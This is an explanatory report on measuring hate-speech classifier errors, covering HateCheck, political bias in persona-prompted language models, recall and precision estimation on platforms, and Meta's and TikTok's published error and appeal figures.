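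This breakdown shows weaknesses that a single score hides. In December 2020, Perspective's identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, classified 76.6% of the sentences correctly. It was right on more than 95% of the sentences in 11 of the 18 tests of hateful content, but on only 15.6% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it.

HateCheck's labels are very consistent (kappa of 0.93), partly because its creators left out the hard cases. They removed sentences on which fewer than four of five annotators supported the intended label, along with others from the same templates. They also excluded humour, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". A high HateCheck score is therefore little evidence that a classifier handles contested political jokes well. HateCheck also doesn't test conversations or images, and its fixed list of sentences misses new slang. *Multilingual HateCheck*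 (2022) extends the method to ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

The labels also depend on a political choice about which groups can be targets of hate speech. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group, while *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hate. A classifier that flags the sentence therefore produces a false positive under HateCheck's definition but may be correct under *HateDay*'s.

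HateCheck warns that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. A platform would still need real posts to measure how often a weakness leads to wrongful flags.

### Rude or intolerant?

People disagree about political speech partly because a single label has to cover both tone and content. Herrmann and colleagues separated the two, defining incivility as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, and intolerance as content that threatens democracy and pluralism, for example through prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes used to disqualify a group. "This minister is a bloody idiot" is uncivil but not intolerant, while "With respect, people of that faith shouldn't be allowed to vote" is intolerant despite its civil tone.

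They applied both labels to 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a public collection that has only one label, hateful or not:

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | 50% | 6% |
| **Uncivil** | 13% | 31% |

A classifier that reacted only to tone would wrongly flag the 13% that are rude but not intolerant, and miss the 6% that are intolerant but polite.

The original hateful label matched intolerance in 89% of cases and incivility in 80%, so it mostly captured content rather than tone. Political intolerance was the exception, as only 35% of the 63 memes that rejected the legitimacy of opposing political views or called for eliminating political actors were originally labelled hateful, compared with 92% of the racist memes. This isn't necessarily a labelling error, because the collection's definition of hate covers attacks based on characteristics such as race and religion. But a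 good score on Hateful Memes is poor evidence that a model can recognise political intolerance.

Herrmann and colleagues also compared the two kinds of mistake using an error asymmetry:

error asymmetry = false-negative rate − false-positive rate

The false-negative rate, or one minus recall, is the share of harmful memes that the model misses. A positive asymmetry means the model misses harmful memes at a higher rate than it flags harmless ones, and a negative one means the reverse. LLaVA and Qwen are small open models that the researchers trained on each set of labels, while GPT-5.1 had no extra training.

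| Model | Label | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| LLaVA | Hateful | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | Hateful | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

(Some asymmetries differ by 0.01 from the rates shown because of rounding.)

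The open models missed less harmful content with the finer labels, and the researchers conclude that errors became more balanced without a substantial increase in wrongful flags. But LLaVA's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 9%, which would matter a great deal on a real platform. If 0.29% of a million posts were harmful, the version trained on intolerance would catch about 1,390 of them instead of 725, but it would wrongly flag about 90,000 harmless posts instead of 10,000. Precision would fall from 6.8% to 1.5%.

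A balanced asymmetry is a questionable goal because a model that got half of each category wrong would score a perfect zero. The two underlying error rates are more informative than the difference between them. The comparison also changed the training labels and the reference labels together, so some of the improvement may have come from intolerance being easier to recognise.

### A protocol for contested political posts

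No labelling method removes political disagreement, but a test can show how much of the result depends on it. For a sample of posts about, say, immigration, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write down the policy before collecting any labels. It should say whether immigrants and party supporters are protected, and where criticism of a policy becomes an attack on people.
2. Draw the posts at random, including posts that the classifier did not flag, and take enough of them to give useful confidence intervals. Without the unflagged posts there is no way to estimate recall.
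3. Recruit several annotators from each political side, and some from the groups under attack. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend the latter but warn that repeated exposure to abuse is harmful, so participation should be voluntary and paid, with mental-health support.
4. Ask every annotator to apply the policy and record which rule they used, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two people reach different verdicts under the same rule, its wording may be unclear. A separate group can give personal opinions, so that the two questions don't become mixed.
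5. Let annotators correct misreadings and let the policy's authors clarify vague rules, but keep the original labels. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* distinguishes disagreement that can be resolved in this way from disagreement rooted in people's identities, and notes that the boundary is gradual.
6. Report kappa within each side and between sides, and how often each side calls a post hateful.
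7. Calculate precision and recall under several labelling rules, with the rules chosen in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering result.

Suppose the classifier flags 100 of the posts. Majorities of both the left-leaning and the right-leaning annotators call 50 of them hateful. Only the left-leaning majority calls another 20 hateful, only the right-leaning majority calls another 10 hateful, and neither majority calls the remaining 20 hateful.

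| A flag is correct if | Precision |
|---|---|
| Both sides call the post hateful | 50% |
| The right-leaning majority does | 60% |
| The left-leaning majority does | 70% |
| Either side does | 80% |

Reporting only the 70% would make the left's reading of the policy the standard without telling the reader. The full table shows that 20 flags are wrongful under both sides' readings, and a better classifier should avoid those. Another 30 depend on which reading is used, and a clearer policy might settle some of them.

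## Do the models treat political sides differently?

A model could be unfair to a political side in several ways. It might miss more attacks on conservatives than on liberals, which would leave conservatives less protected. It might wrongly flag "we should take in fewer refugees" more often than "we should take in more", which would make one side's opinions riskier to post. Or its decisions might change when an operator tells it to answer as a socialist or a nationalist.

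Evidence that a model is unfair in one way does not show that it is unfair in others. A model could catch attacks on both parties equally well and still flag harmless remarks about border control. A model whose verdicts change with an assigned ideology might be even-handed without one. The evidence is strongest that assigned ideologies change verdicts. There is fairly good evidence that models over-flag one political topic, but very little about how they treat each side's ordinary posts.

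Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. The test uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The larger models mostly came out as left-libertarian, but their positions shifted with the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format. The study did not test whether a model's position predicts which hate speech it misses, so these results don't establish whether the models treat political sides differently when classifying hate speech.

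### Telling a model to adopt an ideology

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested six open models using personas, short descriptions of a character for the model to play. They started with 200,000 synthetic personas, ranging from schoolteachers to political activists, according to the University of Queensland (2026), where the researchers work. Each model took the Political Compass Test as each persona. For each model, the researchers then picked 400 personas with extreme positions and had the model classify the same set of posts while playing each one.

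On 10,000 posts about identity groups, the personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, scored 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But its balance between the two types of error depended on the persona's politics:

| Persona | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 0.511 | 0.738 | 0.789 |
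| Authoritarian left | 34.7% | 0.498 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| Libertarian right | 35.2% | 0.500 | 0.809 | 0.782 |
| Libertarian left | 36.7% | 0.495 | 0.835 | 0.779 |

These figures imply that about 2,180 of the posts were hateful. Switching from an authoritarian-right persona to a libertarian-left one would catch about 210 more hateful posts and wrongly flag about 310 more harmless ones, raising the false-positive rate from about 20% to 24%. Accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, because the extra correct flags would offset most of the extra wrongful ones.

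With Qwen2.5-32B, authoritarian-left personas flagged the fewest posts (28.2%), slightly fewer than authoritarian-right personas (29.1%), so left-wing personas did not always flag more than right-wing ones.

### Personas that protect their own side

Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups. The dataset labels all of them hateful, so the share a model flags is its recall.

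| Group attacked | Llama 8B, left personas | Llama 8B, right personas | Llama 70B, left personas | Llama 70B, right personas | Odds ratio, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% | 2.19 |
| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% | 2.23 |
| Communists | 65% | 43% | 69% | 55% | 1.78 |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% | 0.54 |
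| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 56% | 42% | 54% | 62% | 0.73 |

The odds of a flag are the share of posts flagged divided by the share missed. The odds ratio divides the odds for left personas by the odds for right ones. For attacks on liberals, the ratio is (0.696 ÷ 0.304) ÷ (0.510 ÷ 0.490), or about 2.2. A ratio above 1 means that left personas flagged more of the attacks than right personas did.

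The smaller Llama model flagged more attacks on every group when given left personas than when given right ones. The larger Llama model and Qwen2.5-32B caught more of the attacks on the persona's own side. Size may explain the difference between the two Llama models, since they come from the same family, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

Llama 70B was more sensitive to attacks on Republicans, conservatives and right-wingers with right personas than with left ones. The overall averages don't show this, since across all the posts the model caught 63% with left personas and 51% with right ones.

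The Reddit set has no harmless posts, so these results measure missed attacks and can't show, for example, whether a right-wing persona would wrongly flag left-wing opinions. They also compare left personas with right ones, not with the same model without a persona. Few platforms would tell a classifier to take on a Marxist persona, so the study mainly shows how far a prompt can move a model. Under a policy that does not protect political groups, many of the flags on these Reddit posts would be wrongful.

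Debevc and colleagues found smaller effects on hate-speech detection. The average predicted probability of hate varied across personas and ideologies with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. The wording of the instructions had an effect of 0.06 to 0.10 in every model except the smallest, where it was 0.22.

This is compatible with the Reddit result. Debevc and colleagues averaged the probabilities over ten non-political target groups, such as women, Muslims and Christians. If a persona raises the scores of attacks on its own side and lowers the scores of attacks on the other side, the average may not change.

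### Protecting a group and flagging posts about it

Debevc and colleagues also ran their models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B caught 69% of the hate against Muslims, with a precision of 0.58, and 60% of the hate against Christians, with a precision of 0.71. If half the posts in each group's set were hateful, as the paper's description of a balanced test set suggests, the false-positive rates were about 50% in the Muslim set and 25% in the Christian set.

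The model caught more of the hateful posts in the Muslim set, which could be seen as favouring Muslims, but it also wrongly flagged about twice as many of the harmless ones. If those harmless posts include both criticism of Islam and Muslims' own accounts of abuse, people on opposite sides could both fairly complain about the same setting.

The posts differed from group to group, so their wording could explain the gap. Debevc and colleagues say that causal claims about harm to groups need matched tests, in which only the target changes. Fasching and Lelkes ran such tests with synthetic sentences and found that scores for ideological groups varied widely between systems.

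### Safety training and resistance to personas

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) used political personas to compare how safety-trained and "uncensored" models classify explicit and implicit hate speech. Uncensored models have had little of the safety training that teaches most models to decline harmful requests. The models with more safety training reached 69.0% on the study's "strict accuracy" measure, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The uncensored models also changed their answers more when told to adopt a political persona, although some people expect them to judge speech more neutrally.

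The size of the advantage is uncertain. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint reported 78.7% accuracy for the models with more safety training, a lead of 14.6 points, but the published version reported a lead of only 4.9 points. Accuracy reflects both missed hate and wrongful flags, so the result does not show that safety training reduces wrongful flags. The models may also differ in other ways, and the published version attributes the gap to the models as deployed rather than to safety training alone.

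A model that ignores instructions to adopt a left-wing or right-wing persona is more predictable, but it may still consistently favour one side.

All the models failed on irony, which is common in political argument. "Of course, my train was late because of the refugees" may mock a prejudice or express it. A model that can't tell the difference will either flag people mocking the prejudice or miss people who mean it.

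### Talk of border control

The TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, gives better evidence about opinions because its models had no persona. The researchers collected German comments posted between January 2024 and September 2025 under videos from six political parties. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled 25,974 comments about immigration, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them.

The annotators and models answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment was labeled "anti-immigrant" if both answers were yes. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 for the final label in a single question.

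| Topic | Comments labelled by people | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |
| Support for the AfD | 438 | 5% | 11% | 6% | 8% |

(The percentages are the share of comments labelled anti-immigrant.)

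The models rarely flagged comments that simply supported the AfD, a right-wing party that opposes immigration, which suggests that they don't flag comments just for being right-wing. When asked a single question, GPT-5.2 seems to have treated any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. The border control comments it wrongly flagged included remarks aimed at politicians, such as a rhetorical question about who had caused the events of 2015, when Germany admitted large numbers of refugees. Asking two questions removed nearly all the over-flagging of comments about welfare but none of the over-flagging of comments about border control.

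Some of this gap may come from the guidelines rather than the models. The guidelines list demands for stricter borders as a sign of hostility, so a model that flags "Close the borders now" may be applying them more literally than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers' agreement about border control was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06, from 13 comments). A platform that adopted these guidelines would restrict a policy opinion even if its model applied them correctly.

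An independent expert's labels suggest that Qwen3.5 does over-flag. The expert relabelled 120 comments on various topics without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. In notes, the expert described some of these comments as taking restrictive positions without clearly derogating migrants.

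### How a good average hides the error

The researchers then trained small classifiers on the labels and tested them on about 1,020 comments, of which about 11 concerned border control. For classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, border control's share of the false positives was 5.1 times its share of the test set. The ratio was 4.1 with Qwen3.5's labels and 2.4 with human labels.

These multiples come from very few posts. They imply about six wrongful flags per classifier on border control with GPT-5.2's labels and three or four with human labels. The 51 comments in the table above are stronger evidence that models over-flag the topic.

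Leaving out border control changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a slightly higher average score than those trained on human labels, but a larger share of their wrongful flags fell on border control. A developer who looked only at the average score would choose the GPT-5.2 version.

A larger example shows why this matters. Suppose a platform has 10,000 harmless posts, 100 of them about border control. Its classifier wrongly flags 60 of those 100 and 2% of the rest:

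overall false-positive rate = (60 + 198) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2.6%

The overall rate of wrongful flags is close to the 2.0% it would be if the classifier treated border control like every other topic. But the rate for posts about border control is 60%, so someone who writes half their posts about it has an expected rate of (60% + 2%) ÷ 2 = 31%. If most people who write about the topic are on the same political side, that side gets most of the extra wrongful flags.

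Matching the human flag rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When given two questions, GPT-5.2 labelled 63% of the comments on Islam anti-immigrant, close to the crowd's 66%, but it agreed with the crowd on only half of the comments.

### Confident mistakes

A platform can send posts to human reviewers when its classifier is unsure, but this won't catch errors that the classifier makes confidently. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, depending on the underlying model. The share was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. The researchers warn in particular about confident false positives on criticism of immigration policy.

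Those figures are probabilities calculated by small classifiers. A large language model can also output a confidence rating, in words or as a number, but these ratings seem unreliable too. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found overconfidence across the models they tested and concluded that self-reported certainty was not trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues had already reported calibration problems in Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on implicit hate speech.

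### What if one side breaks the rule more often?

If a classifier flags one side's posts more often, that side may simply post more hate. Suppose two sides each publish 10,000 posts, and the classifier has the same recall (80%) and false-positive rate (2%) for both:

| | Hateful posts | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Share of posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 500 | 400 | 190 | 5.9% | 68% |
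| Side B | 250 | 200 | 195 | 4.0% | 51% |

Suppose a classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate for two political sides, but side A posts twice as much hate as side B. Side A could complain that its posts are flagged about 50% more often, and side B that about half its flags are wrongful, compared with a third of side A's. To look for unequal treatment, researchers should compare recall and false-positive rates, not the number of flags or precision.

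The TikTok study partly tests this explanation. The crowd labelled similar shares of comments as hostile under videos of the centre-right CDU/CSU (24.3%) and the AfD (23.3%). GPT-5.2 labelled 31.7% and 28.1% as hostile, a gap of 3.6 percentage points compared with the crowd's 1.0.

The errors did not follow a simple left-right pattern either. GPT-5.2 labelled comments anti-immigrant more often than the crowd did, by 7.4 points under videos from both the CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD, and by 4.8 points under the AfD's. Under the Greens' videos, it did so less often than the crowd. However, people also comment on videos from parties they oppose, so these figures don't show which side the commenters were on.

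Human labels are not a neutral measure of behaviour. The researchers did not screen the six crowdworkers for their politics, and one of them labelled 65% of the welfare comments anti-immigrant, compared with 18% to 33% for the others. When asked a single question, GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of welfare comments anti-immigrant. If all the crowdworkers had labelled like the strictest one, the study might have found little over-flagging about welfare.

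### A test that could separate bias from behaviour

To separate a model's bias from differences in how people behave, a study would need to combine real posts with paired sentences:

1. Establish each writer's political side from a survey or another source independent of the posts. Otherwise, the wording that identifies a side may be the same wording that triggers the flags.
2. Have annotators from both sides label a random sample of each side's posts without seeing the writer's identity or the model's verdict.
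3. Compare recall and false-positive rates between the sides, first overall and then within topics such as border control.
4. Write pairs of harmless opinions as well as pairs of attacks, such as "Germany should admit fewer refugees" and "Germany should admit more refugees".
5. Use the platform's actual prompt, without a persona, and repeat the test with several wordings.

If a model had a higher false-positive rate on one side's real posts but gave both sentences in each pair the same verdict, the likely cause would be differences in the sides' topics or style. If it also gave the paired sentences different verdicts, it would be reacting to the political position or the party named.

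Such a study would need about 3,800 harmless posts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. The TikTok study's 51 border-control comments were enough to detect a gap of about 50 percentage points, but too few to detect a gap of a few points.

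## How are error rates estimated on a running platform, and what do platforms report?

A running platform has no reference labels for most of its posts, so it has to estimate its classifier's errors by labeling random samples and scaling up the results. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall takes far more, because the hateful posts a classifier misses are rare among a huge number of harmless ones. Large platforms publish several figures related to precision, but little about recall and very little about hate speech alone.

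### Estimating both metrics from samples

Suppose users publish one million posts and the classifier flags 10,000 of them. The platform picks 500 flagged posts at random, and annotators apply the policy to each one without seeing the classifier's score. They judge 400 to be hateful, so the estimated precision is 400 ÷ 500 = 80%. About 8,000 of the 10,000 flags are therefore correct and about 2,000 are wrongful.

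Another 500 posts would probably give a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the platform repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision. A common formula is Wilson's:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found in the sample, n is the number of posts sampled, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the interval runs from 76% to 83%.

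To estimate recall, the platform also has to sample the 990,000 posts that the classifier did not flag. Suppose annotators label 2,000 of these and find 2 hateful ones, or 0.1%. That implies about 990 missed posts in total:

recall = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 990) ≈ 89%

But 2 is a very small count. Wilson's interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from 0.027% to 0.36%, or from about 270 missed posts to 3,600, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 69% to 97%. (This treats the 8,000 correct flags as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in precision would widen the range slightly.)

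Labelling ten times as many unflagged posts and finding 20 hateful ones would narrow the range to between 84% and 93%. At 100 posts an hour, the labelling would take 200 hours instead of 20.

Estimated recall is also very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the annotators had found one hateful post instead of two, the estimate would be 94%, and with three it would be 84%. Annotators who mistake one harmless post in 1,000 for hate would label about two posts in this sample hateful even if the classifier had missed nothing.

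### Sampling by score band

The platform can use its labels more efficiently by dividing the unflagged posts into bands by score and labelling a larger share of the bands where hate is more likely. It then scales up each band separately:

missed hateful posts = sum over bands of (posts in the band × hateful share of its sample)

Suppose 40,000 unflagged posts score just below the threshold and 2% of them are hateful, while the other 950,000 score lower and 0.02% of them are hateful. The classifier has missed 800 + 190 = 990 hateful posts, as before. If annotators label 1,000 posts from each band, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 460 posts. With a simple random sample of 2,000, it would be about 700.

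Each band has to be scaled separately because a labelled post stands for 40 posts in the upper band and 950 in the lower band. Someone who pooled the two samples would find about 20 hateful posts in 2,000 and conclude that the classifier had missed roughly 10,000, ten times too many.

Band sampling also shows the effect of lowering the threshold. Flagging the whole upper band would catch 800 more hateful posts and add 39,200 wrongful flags.

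The platform also has to sample the low-scoring band, because a classifier may give low scores to the hate it is worst at recognizing, such as coded language. In the study of one day of Twitter, half of the hateful tweets were outside the top 3.2% of scores. Even if a sample of 1,000 posts from a low-scoring band of 950,000 contained no hate, the platform could be 95% confident only that the whole band contained fewer than about 2,800 hateful posts.

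### Why checking only flagged posts reveals nothing about recall

A sample of flagged posts would show 80% precision whether the classifier had missed 990 hateful posts or 40,000. Recall would be 89% in the first case and 17% in the second.

Adding posts that users report doesn't solve the problem. Suppose users report 100 of the 990 missed posts, and the platform assumes every other unflagged post is harmless. It would calculate recall as 8,000 ÷ 8,100, or 99%. Statisticians call this verification bias. It occurs when a test's result affects whether anyone checks it, as when doctors order a biopsy mainly for patients whose scan looked suspicious.

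### Appeals as evidence

A reversal rate is easy to calculate because platforms already know how many removals they reverse, but it is a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes all 10,000 flagged posts, 2,000 of them wrongly. One in five users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, as does one in 20 of the other users, which makes 400 + 400 = 800 appeals. Among the appealed posts, the reviewer restores half of those wrongly removed and, by mistake, 5% of the hateful ones. That makes 200 + 20 = 220 restored posts, compared with 2,000 wrongful removals.

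| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of removals that were wrong | 20% |
| Share of removals later reversed | 2.2% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 27.5% |

Both reversal rates depend on who appeals. Many people don't appeal, some never notice that their post was removed, and a persistent rule-breaker may appeal every time. The appeals process can also put people off. The European Commission has preliminarily found that the ways Meta lets users challenge moderation decisions fall short of EU law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The reviewer may also repeat the original error, especially if it sees the same text without context or is a model similar to the one that made the error.

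Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows how misleading these rates can be. It covers posts in the EU from January to June 2025:

| Policy | Posts removed | Complaints | Restored after complaint | Share of complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% |
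| Adult nudity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% |

For both hateful conduct and cybersecurity, the number of restored posts equals about 2.5% of removals. Yet complaints succeeded 12% of the time for one and 94% for the other, because people complained about 21% of the hateful-conduct removals but only 3% of the cybersecurity ones. (Some complaints and restorations concern posts removed in earlier periods, so the percentages are approximate.)

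Of the 14 policies listed, hateful conduct had the lowest rate of successful complaints. Meta's hate-speech removals may be unusually accurate, or reviewers may be unusually likely to confirm a colleague's judgement when the rule is open to interpretation. The complaint figures are consistent with either explanation.

Meta also demoted 48,115 posts for hateful conduct, leaving them up but showing them to fewer people. Automated systems made nearly all of these decisions. Meta reversed 46% of the demotions that users complained about, compared with 12% of the removals. The threshold for demotion may be lower, since Meta can demote a post without deciding that it broke a rule.

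Complaints about missed violations have the same limitations. Users complained 1.94 million times that Facebook had left up a post they had reported, and Meta then removed about 190,000 posts, or 10%. Those figures cover every policy and exclude hate speech that nobody reported.

### Meta's precision figures

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. If so, precision was 80% to 90% across all policies. Meta announced at the same time that it would loosen some of its rules and end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States.

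By mid-2025, Meta had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). This doesn't necessarily mean that its enforcement became more accurate, because a platform that removes a quarter as many posts with the same precision also makes 75% fewer mistakes. Meta had refocused its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, so some of the reduction probably came from removing fewer posts.

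Meta published its first worldwide precision figures for the third quarter of 2025:

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | Around 91% | Around 92% |

The first row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the second from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta disclosed in March 2026 that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in between.

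These figures are better evidence than reversal rates because Meta labels samples of the content it has acted on, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method. People judge whether each sampled item broke the rules, and Meta calculates a 95% interval. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The samples span several languages and most types of enforcement.

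A precision of 90% still leaves many wrongful removals. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* (Nightingale) reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day in total. Meta prefers to report mistakes as a share of everything people post, which it puts at less than 0.1%. Since nearly all content is harmless, that share is close to the false-positive rate.

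Readers can infer very little about hate-speech removals from the published precision, because other violations are much more common. Hateful conduct accounted for 3.9% of the posts Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, while spam accounted for 46%. Suppose the worldwide share of hateful conduct is similar and 92% of Meta's other removals are correct. Overall precision would then be 92.1% if 95% of its hate-speech removals were correct, and 90.4% if only half were.

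Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the wrongful removals, using a broader category when a sample is too small. Meta therefore probably has a precision estimate for hate speech, but the figures it publishes combine all types of violation. They also combine decisions by human reviewers with those by automated systems, so they don't show the precision of any particular classifier.

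The closest figure Meta publishes to a rate of missed hate is prevalence, which Meta defines as an estimate of how often people view violating content, rather than the share of posts that violate its rules. Changes in labelling can alter this estimate. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, measured prevalence rose for nudity, graphic violence and bullying, and Meta attributed this largely to better training and procedures for its reviewers.

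Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, which could make much larger samples affordable. But if the model that labels the sample misses the same hate speech as the model that moderates posts, enforcement will look better than it is.

### Language models instead of reviewers

Meta had automated most removals before it began replacing reviewers with language models. In the EU figures for early 2025, automated systems made 81% of Facebook's post removals, but only 49% of those for hateful conduct and 11% of those for violence and incitement. Much of the work left to human reviewers therefore involved judging what people meant.

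Language models are now taking over that work. At Meta, they had replaced about half of human review requests by June 2026, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aims to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same figures. Its headline mentions staff, but the percentages are of review tasks.

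Meta justifies the change by saying that, in tests, the new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the result in full.

If both claims hold for the same posts, the models reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, which moving a threshold usually can't do. But the improvement would be modest. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. With 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer wrongful ones, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to 92%. If the reviewers' recall was 60%, the models' would be 66%.

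Meta's statement leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result:

- **Sample.** It does not give the number of posts or how Meta chose them. Random posts, reported posts and appealed posts would produce very different error rates.
- **Category.** It gives no figure for hate speech alone. If the average includes the earlier test on sexual solicitation, where mistakes fell by more than 60%, the models must have improved by less than 13% in some other areas, or done worse than people.
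- **Language.** Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Covering a language doesn't mean judging it accurately.
- **Reference label.** Someone had to decide whether the model or the reviewer was right. Meta says it compares models with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but doesn't say whether they supplied the labels for this test.

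It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. A result for one may not apply to the other. According to both summaries of the Financial Times report, Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

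Insiders told the Financial Times that the moderation models Meta is rolling out block or hide harmless posts, and that the company lacks adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism, according to heise. In November 2026, employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

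Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures and said that everyone is subject to the same rules and that users can appeal. Both accounts could be true, since the employees describe difficult cases and smaller languages while Meta describes an average. Anonymous complaints can't establish an error rate, and some of these employees may fear for their own jobs. But Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing precision and recall for hate speech in each major language, measured on random samples.

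### Error rates reported under EU law

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and to break the accuracy indicators down by EU language. Neither article sets a formula for these indicators, so platforms have reported different kinds of figures.

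For the first half of 2025, Meta reported an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram. This is the share of automated actions that Meta reversed by the end of July. The rate for Facebook posts ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian.

All 24 language rates are higher than the overall 4.1%, so the overall rate must include many actions against things other than these posts, perhaps advertisements or fake accounts. A language's rate could be high because the automation performs badly in it, because its speakers appeal more often, or because reviewers correct more of the mistakes. Meta calls the measure approximate, because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

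TikTok reports accuracy instead. For the first half of 2025, it gave a rate of 99.2% on about 27.8 million removals (TikTok, 2025). For the second half, it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. That phrase could mean that people checked a random sample, or only that nobody had successfully challenged the decisions, in which case the figure would be 100% minus the reversal rate.

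TikTok's reported error rate tripled in six months, from 0.8% to 2.4%, though TikTok may have changed what it counts. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and 94.1% of the removals were automated, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Over roughly the same period, its moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 to 3,738.

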